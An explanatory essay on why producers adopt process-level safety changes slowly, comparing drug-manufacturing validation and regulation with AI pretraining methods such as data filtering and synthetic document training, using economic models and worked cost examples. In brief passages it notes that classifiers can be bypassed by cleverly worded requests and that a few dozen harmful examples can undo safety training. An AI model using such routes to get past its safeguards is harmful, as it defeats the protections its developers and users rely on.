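# Why safety measures that change costly production processes are adopted slowly, in drug manufacturing and AI pretraining

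## What does it mean to build safety into a production process?

A manufacturer can make a product safer through a process change, which alters how the product is made, or through an added safeguard, such as a test, warning label or guard added after production. Companies often adopt process changes slowly, even some that look cheap and promising, and drug manufacturing has a long history of such delays. A similar issue has now come up with large AI models. Their developers mostly work on safety late in training or after it, while some researchers think the earliest stage of training would be a good place to start.

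Tablet manufacturing shows the difference between checking a product and changing how it is made. Many tablets begin as a powder that the manufacturer wets to form granules, then dries and presses. If the granules are still damp when pressed, the tablets can break down on the shelf. The company can test the water content of tablets from each finished batch and throw the batch away if they contain too much. Or it can improve the drying step, for example by using warmer air or spreading the granules in a thinner layer on each tray. Better drying reduces the number of damp batches, whereas testing only keeps some of them from reaching patients.

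Testing is also limited because many tests destroy the tablet, so the company can test only a sample and infer the quality of the rest. Yu, Amidon and colleagues (2014) write in *Understanding Pharmaceutical Quality by Design* that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) came to recognize that more testing does not necessarily improve a product. They credit the underlying idea to Joseph Juran, a pioneer of industrial quality control, who believed that most quality problems come from how a company designed the product. Drug regulators later turned this idea into quality by design, which means developing a process from an understanding of which inputs and settings determine quality.

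A language model trained on enough microbiology could help someone grow a dangerous pathogen. Its developer can block such answers with a classifier, a separate program that sits between the model and the user and sorts text into allowed and forbidden. Or the developer can remove the relevant papers from the training text, which is called data filtering. A classifier leaves the knowledge in the model, where a cleverly worded request may still reach it, while filtering, if it works, prevents the model from learning it. A process change can also add training text, as in synthetic document training, which uses machine-written stories and articles about how an AI should behave.

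The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, divides safety measures along similar lines. It distinguishes methods that alter a model's weights or training, systems that screen inputs and outputs, and controls on who may use the model. It also reports that developers rely more on post-deployment measures than on methods for limiting what a model knows, because they can implement and assess the post-deployment measures more reliably. This is good evidence of what its members do, but it is harder to know from the outside whether reliability is their only reason.

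### Making and approving a drug

A drug plant usually works in batches, each the quantity produced by one pass through the process under the same conditions. A pass consists of separate steps, which engineers call unit operations: mixing, milling, granulation, drying, compression, coating. Each step has its own settings. For a fluidized bed dryer, which blows warm air up through the granules, Yu and colleagues list the volume, temperature and dew point of the incoming air, the temperature of the product, the exhaust air, the type of filter, how often the filter shakes and the total drying time. The steps also depend on one another. The granules go from the dryer into the tablet press, so their moisture is a result of drying and a starting condition for compression.

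A specification lists the tests a drug has to pass and the limit for each. For a tablet, it may cover identity, strength, uniformity from one tablet to the next, breakdown products, leftover solvent, moisture and how fast the drug dissolves. The company checks samples from each batch against the specification before releasing the batch for sale.

Good manufacturing practice is a set of rules for how a drug plant operates. It requires written procedures, trained staff, clean and calibrated equipment, a record of every batch, and a quality unit with the power to reject a batch. In the United States, a drug from a plant that breaks these rules is legally "adulterated" even if every tablet would pass every test.

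Validation means producing documented evidence that a process reliably yields a product that meets its specification. The company studies the process during development, runs it at commercial scale with heavier sampling than usual, and then keeps watching the results for drift. Nobody can test every tablet, so confidence in the untested ones has to come from this evidence. But the evidence describes the process as it ran at the time, so if the company later raises the dryer temperature, it has to work out how much of the evidence still applies.

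Regulators approve a drug together with the process for making it. An application to sell a new drug contains the results of clinical trials and a description of how the drug is made, including the ingredients, sites, equipment, controls, and each step with its settings. Altering the process later is called a post-approval change. Depending on how much the change could affect quality, the company may need the regulator's consent before selling drugs made with the new process, or may only have to report the change.

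Most of the expense of changing a drying temperature comes from testing the new process rather than from heating. A trial batch uses ingredients and plant time, and new validation batches use more of both. A stability study, in which the company stores samples and tests them at intervals to see whether they last until their expiry date, can take months or years. Sampling a few more tablets from a finished batch is a small job by comparison.

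### Training a language model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts a little at a time. In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in very large amounts of text. The training program adjusts the weights to make the correct token more likely. Midtraining is a shorter stage at the end of pretraining that uses selected, higher-quality data. Post-training then turns the pretrained model, or base model, into an assistant or agent. The developer first trains the model to imitate good answers, then rewards it for answers that people or other models rate more highly.

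*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) used small research models, with 6.9 billion weights each, to study how training text about AI affects a model's conduct. Pretraining used 500 billion tokens of web text. Midtraining used 50 billion, including longer documents, and increased the amount of text the model can take in at once from about 2,000 tokens to about 16,000. In post-training, the team trained the models twice on about two million example conversations, about 4 billion tokens in all, and then on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The example conversations came to less than 1% of the volume of pretraining.

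The proportions differ at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Their post-training now includes long periods of reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and the training program rewards success. This can use a great deal of computing. Even so, a developer can try a new piece of post-training on an existing base model and go back to that base model if the result is bad.

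When deploying a trained model, the developer adds classifiers on its inputs and outputs, checks on who its users are, and limits on which outside systems it can reach. These safeguards use computing power every time someone uses the model, but the developer can replace a faulty classifier without retraining the model.

Post-training is hard to classify as either a process change or an added safeguard. It alters the model's weights, so strictly it is part of the process, but it comes late and leaves pretraining unchanged. According to the Frontier Model Forum, current safety training changes a model's surface behavior without changing what the model is able to do, and a few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough to undo it. This is part of the reason for looking at earlier stages. How early a measure comes in the process probably explains delays in adoption better than whether it counts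 as part of the process.

### The cost of a frontier training run

Frontier developers rarely publish what a training run costs, so the available figures are mostly outside estimates. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development, estimates that it cost $490 million to train Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. The estimate assumes 246 million hours on H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Epoch AI considers the number of chip-hours significantly uncertain because xAI's public statements were often vague. It does not divide the total between pretraining and later stages.

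Each of the small models that Tice and colleagues trained took about 20,000 H100-hours, or about $40,000 at the rental price of roughly $2 an hour that Epoch AI uses for Grok 4. Grok 4 took about 12,000 times as many hours. A research group can afford to train several versions of a small model that differ in one respect and compare them, as Tice and colleagues did, but nobody does this with a model like Grok 4.

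In mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, though there have probably been larger ones since, given how fast budgets have grown. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That total covers the entire company, including the cost of serving customers, so it doesn't show how much a single run costs.

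Running continuously, 100,000 H100s would take a little over 100 days to complete 246 million GPU-hours, and 200,000 would take half that. Training time for frontier models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Epoch also argues that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, because chips and algorithms improve so quickly that a developer who started later with better ones would overtake them. If the current trend continues, frontier runs will reach that limit around 2027, with an estimated range of 2025 to 2029.

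The same reasoning applies to a run that goes wrong. In Epoch AI's model, algorithms improve about threefold a year, so a developer that has to start again loses several months while its competitors keep improving. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a very large pretrained model released in February 2025, illustrates the risk, although the case has nothing to do with safety methods. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says the release was widely seen as disappointing. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the publication he believes OpenAI thought the model was worse at coding than a smaller one from Anthropic.

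Developers try to avoid such surprises by experimenting first. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs for released models. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and other work. They estimate that final runs took about 23% of this spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. The sample is small and the error bars are wide, but the estimated share is a minority at all three companies.

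Some of those experiments are what Epoch AI calls "derisking runs", which prepare for a final run. A proxy run is a smaller, cheaper run used to predict what a change will do at full size. It's not obvious whether these budgets help or hinder safety. A developer that already spends billions on experiments can afford to test a safety method too, but the method has to compete for that computing with every idea for making the model more capable.

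### Why a late stage is easier to change

An early change alters the input to every later step. Granules from a new drying step may behave differently in the press, so the company has to check the compression settings, then the finished tablets, then how they keep in storage. Changing the pretraining text produces a base model with different weights, so the developer must repeat midtraining and post-training and test the result again for capability and safety. The developer also has to check any classifiers it tuned to the old model's answers. Adding a new classifier after these steps leaves them unchanged.

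Midtraining falls between pretraining and post-training. Tice and colleagues found that adding their safety documents only in midtraining, the last tenth of base-model training, gave most of the benefit. A developer could therefore try the method on an existing base model without paying for pretraining again, but would still have to do post-training afterward.

A drug company may make the same tablet by the same process for decades, so a process change interrupts something that works. An AI developer, by contrast, pretrains a new base model every so often anyway, and must then redo all the later stages whether or not it has changed anything for safety. If it adds a safety method to a run that was already going to happen, repeating those stages costs nothing extra. The developer still risks discovering problems late, because the effect of a change in the pretraining data may only become clear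 after post-training, when the money has been spent. By then the developer will have changed many other things in the same run, so if the model turns out worse than expected, it can be hard to tell which change was responsible.

How serious this danger is depends on how well the producer understands its process. Yu and colleagues consider a drug manufacturing process well understood when the manufacturer can identify and explain every critical source of variation, the process keeps that variation under control, and the manufacturer can predict the product's quality accurately and reliably. A drying step can meet this demanding standard, but pretraining does not come close when the quality in question is the assistant's behavior. Developers can forecast fairly well how accurately a larger model will predict text, but they have much less basis for predicting how a change in the data will affect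 what the finished assistant does.

### The question, stated precisely

Why would a producer delay a process change that is cheap to carry out and expected to improve safety?

"Cheap to carry out" refers here to the direct expense, meaning the warmer air or the computing needed to run a filter over the training text. It excludes the cost of new validation and the loss if the change spoils a product that used to work, because those may well explain the slow adoption and need to be considered separately. "Expected" means the best evidence available beforehand points toward an improvement. Often outside researchers hold that expectation, and the producer may have seen less of the evidence or may know of problems that the researchers do not. "Delay" includes waiting for the next product or the next training run, which can be reasonable.

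One possible reason for not adopting a change is that it isn't good enough. An effect in a model with 6.9 billion weights might shrink or vanish in a much larger one. The method might damage something that users value, or add little to existing safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum raises such objections to data filtering, arguing that much of the knowledge that could help an attacker also helps people develop vaccines or defend computer systems, and that a model may work out a dangerous procedure from harmless information that the filter left in. Where such objections hold, a developer is right to decline the method, and its decision shouldn't be counted as slow adoption.

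## Why would a producer delay a change that is expected to help?

A company may delay a good change because it expects to learn something by waiting, because the switch would interrupt production, or because nobody would notice the benefit. Regulators may take longer with the first company to make the change, or the benefit may go mostly to people outside the company. Researchers have studied these reasons separately, usually with other industries in mind. Each reason leads to a different prediction about what would speed up adoption.

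### Waiting for information

According to *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1991), a company making most investments can't get its money back, but it can usually wait before investing. The economists Dixit and Pindyck (1994) compare such a company to the holder of a financial option, who has the right to buy something later but doesn't have to. Investing uses up the option, so a company that acts now gives up the value of waiting for better information, known as the option value of waiting.

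Suppose a machine costs $100m, and next year the company will learn whether it is worth $180m or $60m, with even odds. Buying today gives an expected gain of $20m. If the company waits, it buys only if the machine turns out to be worth $180m, so it has an even chance of gaining $80m. That chance is worth about $36m today if the company discounts a year's delay at 10%. So the company does better to wait, even though buying today would be profitable on average.

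Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, had already stated the general rule that a company should invest only when the cost of delay exceeds the expected value of what it would learn by waiting. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, ran simulations in which, under reasonable assumptions, a company did best to wait until the benefits were twice the cost. A company that declines a change worth one and a half times its cost could therefore be making the right decision, even though an outsider might call it inertia.

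Real companies seem to behave roughly like this. Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, points out that firms wait to invest until the price of their product is well above its long-run average cost. They also keep loss-making operations open for long periods. Option value explains both habits, but managers who dislike change might also explain them, and the pattern alone isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

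*Irreversible Investment* (2008) explains that a company needs a higher return before investing when the worst outcomes are more likely, because those are the cases in which it would most like its money back. A drug company unsure whether a new dryer will save 5% or 15% of its costs has little reason to wait. It has much more reason to wait if there is a small chance that the dryer will ruin six months of production.

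If this explanation is right, producers will adopt a change faster when they can undo it or test it cheaply, and a small subsidy for the method itself won't help much. But waiting only has value if producers learn something in the meantime, and they learn nothing if each is waiting for another to try the change first.

Competition can weaken the case for waiting. In *Can Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment?*, Mason and Weeds (2003) modeled investment when the first company to invest gains an advantage, and found that this advantage can shrink or even eliminate the value of waiting. An AI developer that is first with a more capable model can win customers from its rivals. Being first with a safety method probably wins fewer customers, so the same developer might reasonably rush a method that improves capability and delay a safety method that is no riskier technically. Mason and Weeds did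 not test this inference from their model.

### Losing output during the switch

Even a change that everyone knows will work can be expensive to introduce. Staff have to learn the new equipment, early batches may fail, and the plant may have to run slowly or stop. Holmes, Levine and Schmitz call these problems switchover disruptions in *Monopoly and the Incentive to Innovate When Adoption Involves Switchover Disruptions* (2012). The cost of adopting a technology therefore includes the profit on sales that the company loses or has to postpone.

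This cost rises with the profit on each unit. If a plant loses a million tablets during a switch, the company gives up $10,000 when each tablet earns one cent, and $10m when each earns $10. Holmes and colleagues use this to explain why monopolies innovate less. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopoly sells less than a competitive industry would, so it has less output over which to spread the fixed cost of a new technology. Switchover disruptions add a second reason, since a monopoly charges more and so loses more on each missing unit.

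So we would expect companies with the highest profit margins to be the slowest to change a working process, and to prefer changing it when sales are low or when they are replacing the product anyway. In drug manufacturing, that would mean more delay for a patented drug than for a cheap generic, all else being equal, but companies also differ in other ways, such as how much money they have for engineering. The paper is mainly theoretical and doesn't measure how much disruptions delay safety improvements in particular.

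This reason applies less directly to AI. A developer can keep selling its current model while it trains the next one, so adding a safety method to the new run does not interrupt sales. The developer would lose sales later if the method caused problems that delayed the new model's release.

### Preventing something nobody sees

Everett Rogers (2002), in *Diffusion of preventive innovations*, argued that people are slow to adopt innovations that require action now to avoid something bad later, partly because the reward is delayed. *Healthy Food as a New Technology* applies his idea to diet and adds that the bad event might never have happened anyway. Someone who avoids a heart attack by eating well therefore can't know that the diet prevented it.

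*Diffusion of innovations* (Rogers, 2003) tells the well-known story of how slowly the British Navy adopted citrus against scurvy. In 1601 Captain James Lancaster gave daily lemon juice to the sailors on one of his four ships, and they stayed healthy. On the other three, 110 of 278 men had died by the middle of the voyage. The navy physician James Lind cured scurvy patients with oranges and lemons in 1747, yet the navy didn't adopt citrus until 1795, and Britain's merchant fleet didn't until 1865. During the same period the navy readily accepted new ships and guns.

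The scurvy case is weaker evidence for Rogers's theory of prevention than it looks, because the deaths were obvious. Rogers himself attributes the delay to the fact that other remedies had supporters, that Captain Cook's reports from the Pacific did not support citrus, and that Lind was not prominent. The case does support the more general point that a good trial result may not be enough to get a measure adopted.

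Seat belts fit the theory better. American carmakers offered them as an option on most models from the early 1960s, but according to *A Half Century of Attempts to Re-Solve Vehicle Occupant Safety*, only 9% of cars had them in 1963 and about 30% in 1966. A survey found that only 44% of people who had chosen to buy belts wore them all the time. In *Accident probabilities and seat belt usage*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978) explain that the probability of a hazard influences people more than its severity, and that the probability of injury on any one car trip is tiny. A driver who considers each trip separately may never see a reason to buckle up, although the lifetime risk is considerable.

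Similar problems arise inside companies. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, studied why most efforts to improve processes produce little, although the same techniques succeed dramatically at a few firms. They concluded that the failures came from how an improvement program interacts with the organization, much more than from the technique itself. The title quotes one of their interviewees. The Systems Thinker's *Superstitious Learning* describes the incentive behind the problem, which is that companies reward people who resolve crises over those who prevent them. Repairing a defect also gives a quick and certain result, while improving the process that caused it takes time and may not work.

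There is some evidence against the theory. Kuperstein-Blasco and Mäkinen (2023), in *Recognizing the preventive quality in the adoption of innovations*, surveyed 284 people in Finland about renting a solar panel or signing up for solar electricity. They expected the products' preventive purpose, reducing climate change, to make people less interested, but it was the strongest positive influence on people's intention to adopt. However, the respondents had come to an electricity company's website and chosen to answer. They also reported what they intended to do rather than what they did, and it takes little effort to say in a survey that one cares about the climate.

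If Rogers is right, a producer will adopt a change that improves performance sooner than a safety change with the same cost and risk, and its interest in safety will rise sharply after an accident. Producers should also adopt a change sooner if they can try it on a small scale. Rogers describes a study of Iowa farmers who all tried hybrid seed corn on part of their land before planting it everywhere. Frontier developers can try a method on a small model, but the results may not carry over to a large model as well as they do from one field of corn to the next.

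### The cost of going first

Ariel Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care and the Regulation of Medical Technology*, studied US approvals of high-risk medical devices, such as pacemakers and artificial heart valves, from 1977 to 2007. The first company to enter a new product category spent 34% longer (7.2 months) in the approval process than the second. Stern estimates that tying up capital for those extra months adds at least 7% to the total cost of bringing a device to market. She published the same finding in a journal as *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017).

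Stern found little sign that the first device in a category takes longer to approve because the FDA has to learn how it works. The agency approved the first implanted defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms, in 1984. From 1997 it placed some redesigned versions in new categories, and the first device in each still took longer to approve, although the FDA by then knew the technology well.

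The lack of settled criteria seems to matter more. Companies began submitting drug-coated stents, which hold arteries open, in 2002. The FDA did not publish its criteria for judging them until 2008, after five applications and four approvals. Stern found that approval times for stents and eight other kinds of device fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months, after the agency published such guidance. The effect is large, though nine kinds of device is a small sample.

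The first company can therefore end up paying for a precedent that its competitors use for free. Stern found that companies short of money are less likely to go first. Among makers of heart devices, their share of first entrants was 25% to 52% lower than their share of followers, depending on how she defined being short of money. In *Regulating the Innovators* (2023), the economist Parker Rogers found more and better new technology after the FDA relaxed its rules for some established types of device, with the largest gains among small firms and firms with little regulatory experience.

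The rules also benefit the companies that face them. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2015) estimated that without the information from testing, fear of risk would severely reduce the use of new devices. A company that goes first may be delayed seven months by the regulator and still sell more than it would have in a market where nobody trusted its product.

This explanation may not apply as well to other products. An earlier study that Stern cites found a slight advantage for the first new drug in a market, with the second taking about a week longer to approve. Stern thinks first entrants fare better with drugs because drugs have long been regulated and are more similar to one another, which makes the requirements clearer. She also studied new products rather than changes to how existing ones are made, where filing costs are a further burden. Still, her results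 suggest that a drug company would hesitate to be first with a type of process that reviewers have no agreed way to judge, and that published criteria would help.

No US regulator approves an AI developer's training methods in advance, so the delay Stern measured has no direct equivalent in US AI development. But the first developer to use a safety method in a full-size run still pays to discover the method's problems, and its rivals can learn from whatever it publishes.

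### Benefits that go to other people

A producer can also reject a safety change that it fully understands. Suppose a change costs $5m and prevents $50m of expected harm, but only $3m of that harm would have fallen on the company, through lawsuits and lost customers. The company would lose $2m by adopting the change, while society as a whole would gain $45m. Economists call the benefit to others, here $47m, an external benefit.

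Medical sterilization may be an example. Many manufacturers sterilize their products with gamma rays from radioactive cobalt, which a terrorist could steal to make a dirty bomb. Switching to another method would remove that danger for the public. But *Unintended consequences of the potential phase-out of gamma irradiation* warns that manufacturers might have to redesign products and revalidate the sterilization process, the product and its packaging. A manufacturer would pay for all of this and get almost none of the security benefit. The example doesn't show how often this problem causes delay, since a manufacturer might also hesitate because it doubts that the new method sterilizes as well.

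If producers delay because most of the harm falls on other people, more information won't speed adoption. Adoption will depend on whether the law, liability or customers make producers bear more of the harm, and producers will be quicker to adopt changes that protect their own plants, staff or reputation. This explanation seems to fit AI well, because if a model helped someone release a pathogen, most of the victims would not be the developer's customers. Seat belts suggest that it isn't the whole explanation, though, because most people didn't buy them even though most of the benefit goes to the buyer.

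### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an AI developer is considering a pretraining safety method that costs $5m and would bring $20m in benefits, perhaps by reducing the need for safeguards later. There is a 5% chance that the method spoils the training run, at a loss of $800m. A loss of that size is plausible, since Grok 4 cost an estimated $490m to train and starting again would also take months. For simplicity, the developer counts the $20m benefit and the $5m cost whether or not the run is spoiled, and counts the $800m as an additional loss if it is.

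If the developer adopts the method without testing it, the expected value in millions of dollars is:

20 − 5 − (0.05 × 800) = 20 − 5 − 40 = −25

It should refuse. Even if the method were free, the expected value would be −$20m. The expected loss from a spoiled run is $40m, eight times the cost of the method, so a researcher who points out that the method costs only $5m does not address the main objection. Adopting the method without a test would break even only if the chance of a spoiled run fell from 5% to just under 2%, or the loss fell from $800m to $300m.

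Now suppose the developer can first run a pilot for $5m. The pilot catches 80% of bad changes and never raises a false alarm. A good method always passes, which accounts for 95% of cases. A bad one slips through in another 1%, a fifth of the remaining 5%. The developer therefore adopts the method in 96% of cases and gains $15m each time, but in 1% of cases it also loses a run:

(0.96 × 15) − (0.01 × 800) − 5 = 14.4 − 8 − 5 = +1.4

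With the pilot, the change goes from clearly not worthwhile to narrowly worthwhile. If someone else pays for the pilot, the value rises to +$6.4m. The developer therefore has a reason to wait if a rival or a public institute is likely to run the pilot and publish the result, since waiting saves it $5m. Its rivals can make the same calculation, and if they all wait, nobody runs the pilot.

A good pilot is not always enough. Suppose the chance that the method spoils a run is 10% instead of 5%, and everything else stays the same. The pilot still catches 80% of bad changes, but now 2% of cases are bad methods that pass:

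(0.92 × 15) − (0.02 × 800) − 5 = 13.8 − 16 − 5 = −7.2

| What the developer does | 5% chance of a spoiled run | 10% chance of a spoiled run |
|---|---|---|
| Does not adopt | $0 | $0 |
| Adopts without testing | −$25m | −$65m |
| Pays for a pilot, adopts if it is clean | +$1.4m | −$7.2m |
| Gets the pilot free, adopts if it is clean | +$6.4m | −$2.2m |

If the chance of a spoiled run is 10%, the developer should refuse the change even if the pilot is free and finds no problem. A clean result lowers that chance to about 2.2%, and 2.2% of $800m is more than the $15m the developer stands to gain. If the developer has to pay for the pilot, the pilot would need to catch about 89% of bad changes for the developer to break even. The decision depends heavily on two numbers that nobody knows well, the chance of a spoiled run and the share of bad changes that a pilot would catch. Two careful developers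 who guess differently could reach opposite decisions about the same method.

The developer's calculation excludes the benefit to the public. If adoption is also worth $30m to the public, testing the method first and adopting it after a clean pilot produces an average net gain of about $20m for the developer and the public combined, even with the 10% chance of a spoiled run. The developer would still lose $7.2m on average, so it has good reason to refuse unless someone pays it to accept or the law requires it to.

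## How did validation discourage improvements in drug manufacturing?

A drug company that wants to improve an approved process has to validate the new version and then get regulators to accept it, often in dozens of countries. The FDA acknowledged in 2004 that this system makes companies reluctant to try. It is harder to establish how much of the delay the system causes, because companies have other reasons to leave a working process alone, and most of the evidence comes from the companies.

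### One change, from proposal to use

Suppose a company dries the granules for a tablet on trays in an oven and wants to switch to a fluidized bed dryer, which would dry them faster and more evenly. The drug and the recipe for the tablet would stay the same.

The company first dries small quantities in the laboratory at different settings until it finds a range that works. Then it installs a full-size dryer, makes validation batches (by convention, three in a row), and puts some of the tablets into a stability study. If the results are good, the quality department approves the change and the company can file it with regulators.

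US rules sort manufacturing changes by how much they could affect the drug's quality:

| Type of filing | Example | When the company may sell the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Prior-approval supplement | Equipment that works on a different principle | After the FDA approves it |
| Changes being effected in 30 days | A new container that does not affect quality | 30 days after the FDA receives the filing, unless it objects |
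| Changes being effected | An extra test that gives more assurance of quality | When the FDA receives the filing |
| Annual report | Replacement equipment of the same design | At once; the company tells the FDA in its next yearly report |

The new dryer would probably need a prior-approval supplement. If the company instead added a moisture test for the finished tablets, it could start using the test as soon as the FDA received the filing. So the rules make an added safeguard quicker to introduce than a process change, even when the process change would improve quality more. This is reasonable, because an extra test can hardly make the tablets worse, while a new dryer could, and some process changes have harmed patients.

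The wait for approval of a manufacturing change is fairly short in the United States. *Breaking Through Obstacles to Improve Drug Manufacturing* (Shanley, 2017) quotes Anders Vinther, then chief quality officer at the drug company Sanofi, as saying that approval might take four months from the FDA, compared with five years for the whole world.

Other countries often ask for different evidence. *An Evaluation of Postapproval CMC Change Timelines* (Harris, Vanhooren and colleagues, 2023) studied changes at Pfizer (CMC stands for chemistry, manufacturing and controls). The United States and the European Union ask for up to six months of stability data when a company files a change, while some countries ask for more than twelve. The company may have to wait another six months or more before it can file in those countries. Brazil and South Africa don't accept another change to a drug while they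 are reviewing an earlier one. Armenia waits for Russia to approve a change, and Russia may wait for the European Union or another country.

Some countries also lack a simple procedure for small changes. Pfizer's local staff reported that adding a second factory for the active ingredient can require an entirely new application in Malaysia or Vietnam, whereas in the United States or the European Union the company may only need to notify the authorities.

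### Why a company runs two versions of a process

*Approaches to Design an Efficient, Predictable Global Post-approval Change Management System* (Vinther, Ramnarine et al., 2024) describes a hypothetical company that files one change in 60 countries on the same day. Thirty-five countries approve it within six months, ten more within a year and another eight during the second year. The last seven take up to five years. Until those seven approve the change, the company can't sell the new version there, so it has to keep making the old one or build up a large stock of it. Some companies avoid this by not introducing a change anywhere until enough countries have approved it, so patients in the fastest countries also have to wait.

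Waiting for approvals can greatly delay the return on an investment. Suppose the new dryer costs $4m to buy, validate and file, and saves $2m a year once the company uses it for every tablet. If every country approved it at once, it would pay for itself in two years. Now suppose the approvals arrive at the end of each period in the 60-country example, sales are equal in every country, and keeping the old oven running costs $0.5m a year. The dryer then saves about $0.6m in the first year, $1.5m in the second and just under $1.8m a year after that. After subtracting the yearly cost of the old oven, the company needs about 4.3 years to recover its $4m. The real delay would probably be shorter, because the largest markets tend to approve changes early.

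Large companies handle thousands of these filings a year. Vinther and his coauthors collected figures from 18 companies, which received 146,550 approvals between 2019 and 2021, or about 2,700 per company per year. The total counts each country's approval separately and covers only changes that needed approval in advance. About 28% of the approvals took more than six months, the longest review that the World Health Organization recommends for major changes to vaccines and biological drugs. Only one of 156 countries met that limit for every change, and 33 missed it for more than half of the changes.

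Harris and colleagues counted more than 5,900 changes at Pfizer, which led to 20,000 country submissions that were approved from 2016 to 2020. That is roughly 1,200 changes and 4,000 submissions a year. On average, there were fewer than four countries per change, so a change that needs approval in 60 countries is far from typical, although the count leaves out later approvals.

The long delays mostly affect changes that are submitted in several regions and need the strictest review. For about 790 of these, the Pfizer team measured the time from the first approval anywhere to approval in each other country. In Kuwait, half of the changes were approved within 24 months, but reaching 90% took 43 months. In 15 of the 97 countries studied, reaching 90% took three years or more. These figures include any time Pfizer spent collecting extra data or delaying its own filing, so they don't measure the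 regulators' speed alone.

When several changes to one drug overlap, the number of versions multiplies. Vinther told Shanley that Sanofi once made 83 batches of a vaccine in 55 different versions in a single year. Melissa Seymour of the biotechnology company Biogen said her company had sometimes gone back to an older process to make enough stock for countries that hadn't yet approved the new one. An improvement meant to simplify production can complicate it for several years.

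Regulators eventually approve almost all of these changes. In an informal survey of major vaccine manufacturers, more than 99% of the changes that needed prior approval received it. Vinther cites this as a reason to require far fewer filings. But companies know that a regulator will examine each change, and they presumably drop the doubtful ones before filing. The high approval rate therefore doesn't show whether the reviews are useless or make companies more careful.

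### What the FDA found in 2004

In September 2004 the FDA published guidance on process analytical technology, which means measuring materials during production so that the company can control the process as it runs. *PAT* (2004) described the industry as generally "hesitant" to bring innovations into manufacturing and called this undesirable for public health. Companies often cited uncertainty about the regulator as one reason. The FDA observed that companies treated many procedures as frozen and handled many changes through regulatory filings. It also mentioned scientific and technical problems but did not specify them.

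The FDA also accepted some responsibility in *Pharmaceutical cGMPs for the 21st Century* (2004), the final report of a two-year review. According to the report, the agency used to control nearly every aspect of drug manufacturing because it involved so many uncertainties. The resulting "perceived, and sometimes real, regulatory hurdles" had often made companies reluctant to change processes and equipment.

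The FDA's *Innovation and Continuous Improvement in Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2004) describes how a manufacturing process becomes fixed. When a company applies for approval, it may submit little more than the settings it used for a few early batches. After approval, those settings become commitments to the regulator that the plant's operators must reproduce exactly. The company may not have shown that these settings are the best ones, or how far the plant could safely depart from them. Because the regulator has so little data about other settings, almost any change needs a filing. The report sums up the resulting attitude as "the product is approved and validated - do not change."

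The working group also noticed that the system discourages companies from learning about their own processes. Specifications often allow no failures among the tablets in a sample. If one tablet in 1,000 falls outside the limits, a sample of 10 has about a 1% chance of containing a bad one, while a sample of 1,000 has a 63% chance. A company that tests more tablets from the same batch is therefore much more likely to have to investigate the batch and perhaps reject it. This gives the company a reason to avoid collecting the data it would need to understand the process and justify an improvement.

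The working group attributed most of the industry's inefficiency to "self-imposed" constraints, including fixed processes and the reliance on testing. This understates the FDA's role a little, since its approvals turned early settings into commitments. But companies decide how much to learn about a process before they apply, so a company that submits settings it barely understands is partly responsible for being stuck with them.

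### Rules and fears about rules

A written rule requires a company to file an application with the FDA for a new dryer. The company may also expect reviewers to dislike an unfamiliar type of dryer. That expectation isn't based on a written rule, but it can be enough to stop the project. The company can find out for sure only by filing the application.

As with the medical devices that Stern studied, the first company to use a new manufacturing technology carries most of the burden. The National Academies' *Innovations in Pharmaceutical Manufacturing on the Horizon* (2021), a report by an expert committee that advises the FDA, explains that the agency formally reviews a manufacturing technology only as part of an application for a particular drug. The first user therefore has to answer every question about the technology, and any delay holds up that drug. Jim Agalloco, a consultant whom Shanley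 interviewed, called this a Catch-22 because nobody will use a technology until the FDA accepts it, and the FDA can't accept it until somebody files an application that includes it.

Some fears about how regulators would respond to new methods remain untested. The National Academies' *Barriers to Innovations in Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2020), a workshop summary, describes Aprecia, which makes tablets by 3D printing. Its first application left out other new methods, such as continuous blending, because the company feared that too much novelty in one filing would cause trouble. Nobody knows whether the FDA would have objected, because it never had the chance. Jae Yoo, Aprecia's chief technology officer, told the workshop that perceived barriers might be harder to overcome than real ones.

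In other cases the fear was justified. Nosal, Cauchon and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers to Innovation in Pharmaceutical Manufacturing Insights From Five Case Studies*, describe a plan to move 75 drugs into a new kind of glass vial that breaks less often. The plan was to sort the drugs into families and test representative ones. An FDA team set up to help with unfamiliar technologies largely supported this, but the agency's assessors later asked for stability results for all 75. The assessors may have been right, since glass that suits one drug can react with another. But a company that had relied on the team's early support would have badly underestimated the time it needed.

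A second company in the same collection developed a laboratory method to replace at least four older tests for biological drugs. During clinical development, the FDA asked it to keep running the old tests alongside the new method for an extended period. Maik Jornitz, chief executive of G-CON, which makes prefabricated cleanrooms, had told Shanley in 2017 that companies were avoiding rapid tests for microbes because they feared this kind of double work.

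The National Academies committee saw such cases as part of a wider gap between FDA leaders, who encourage new technology in speeches, and the reviewers who handle applications under tight deadlines. The obstacle is the company's reasonable guess about how a reviewer will behave, not a written rule. Statements from FDA leaders won't change that guess unless reviewers also behave differently.

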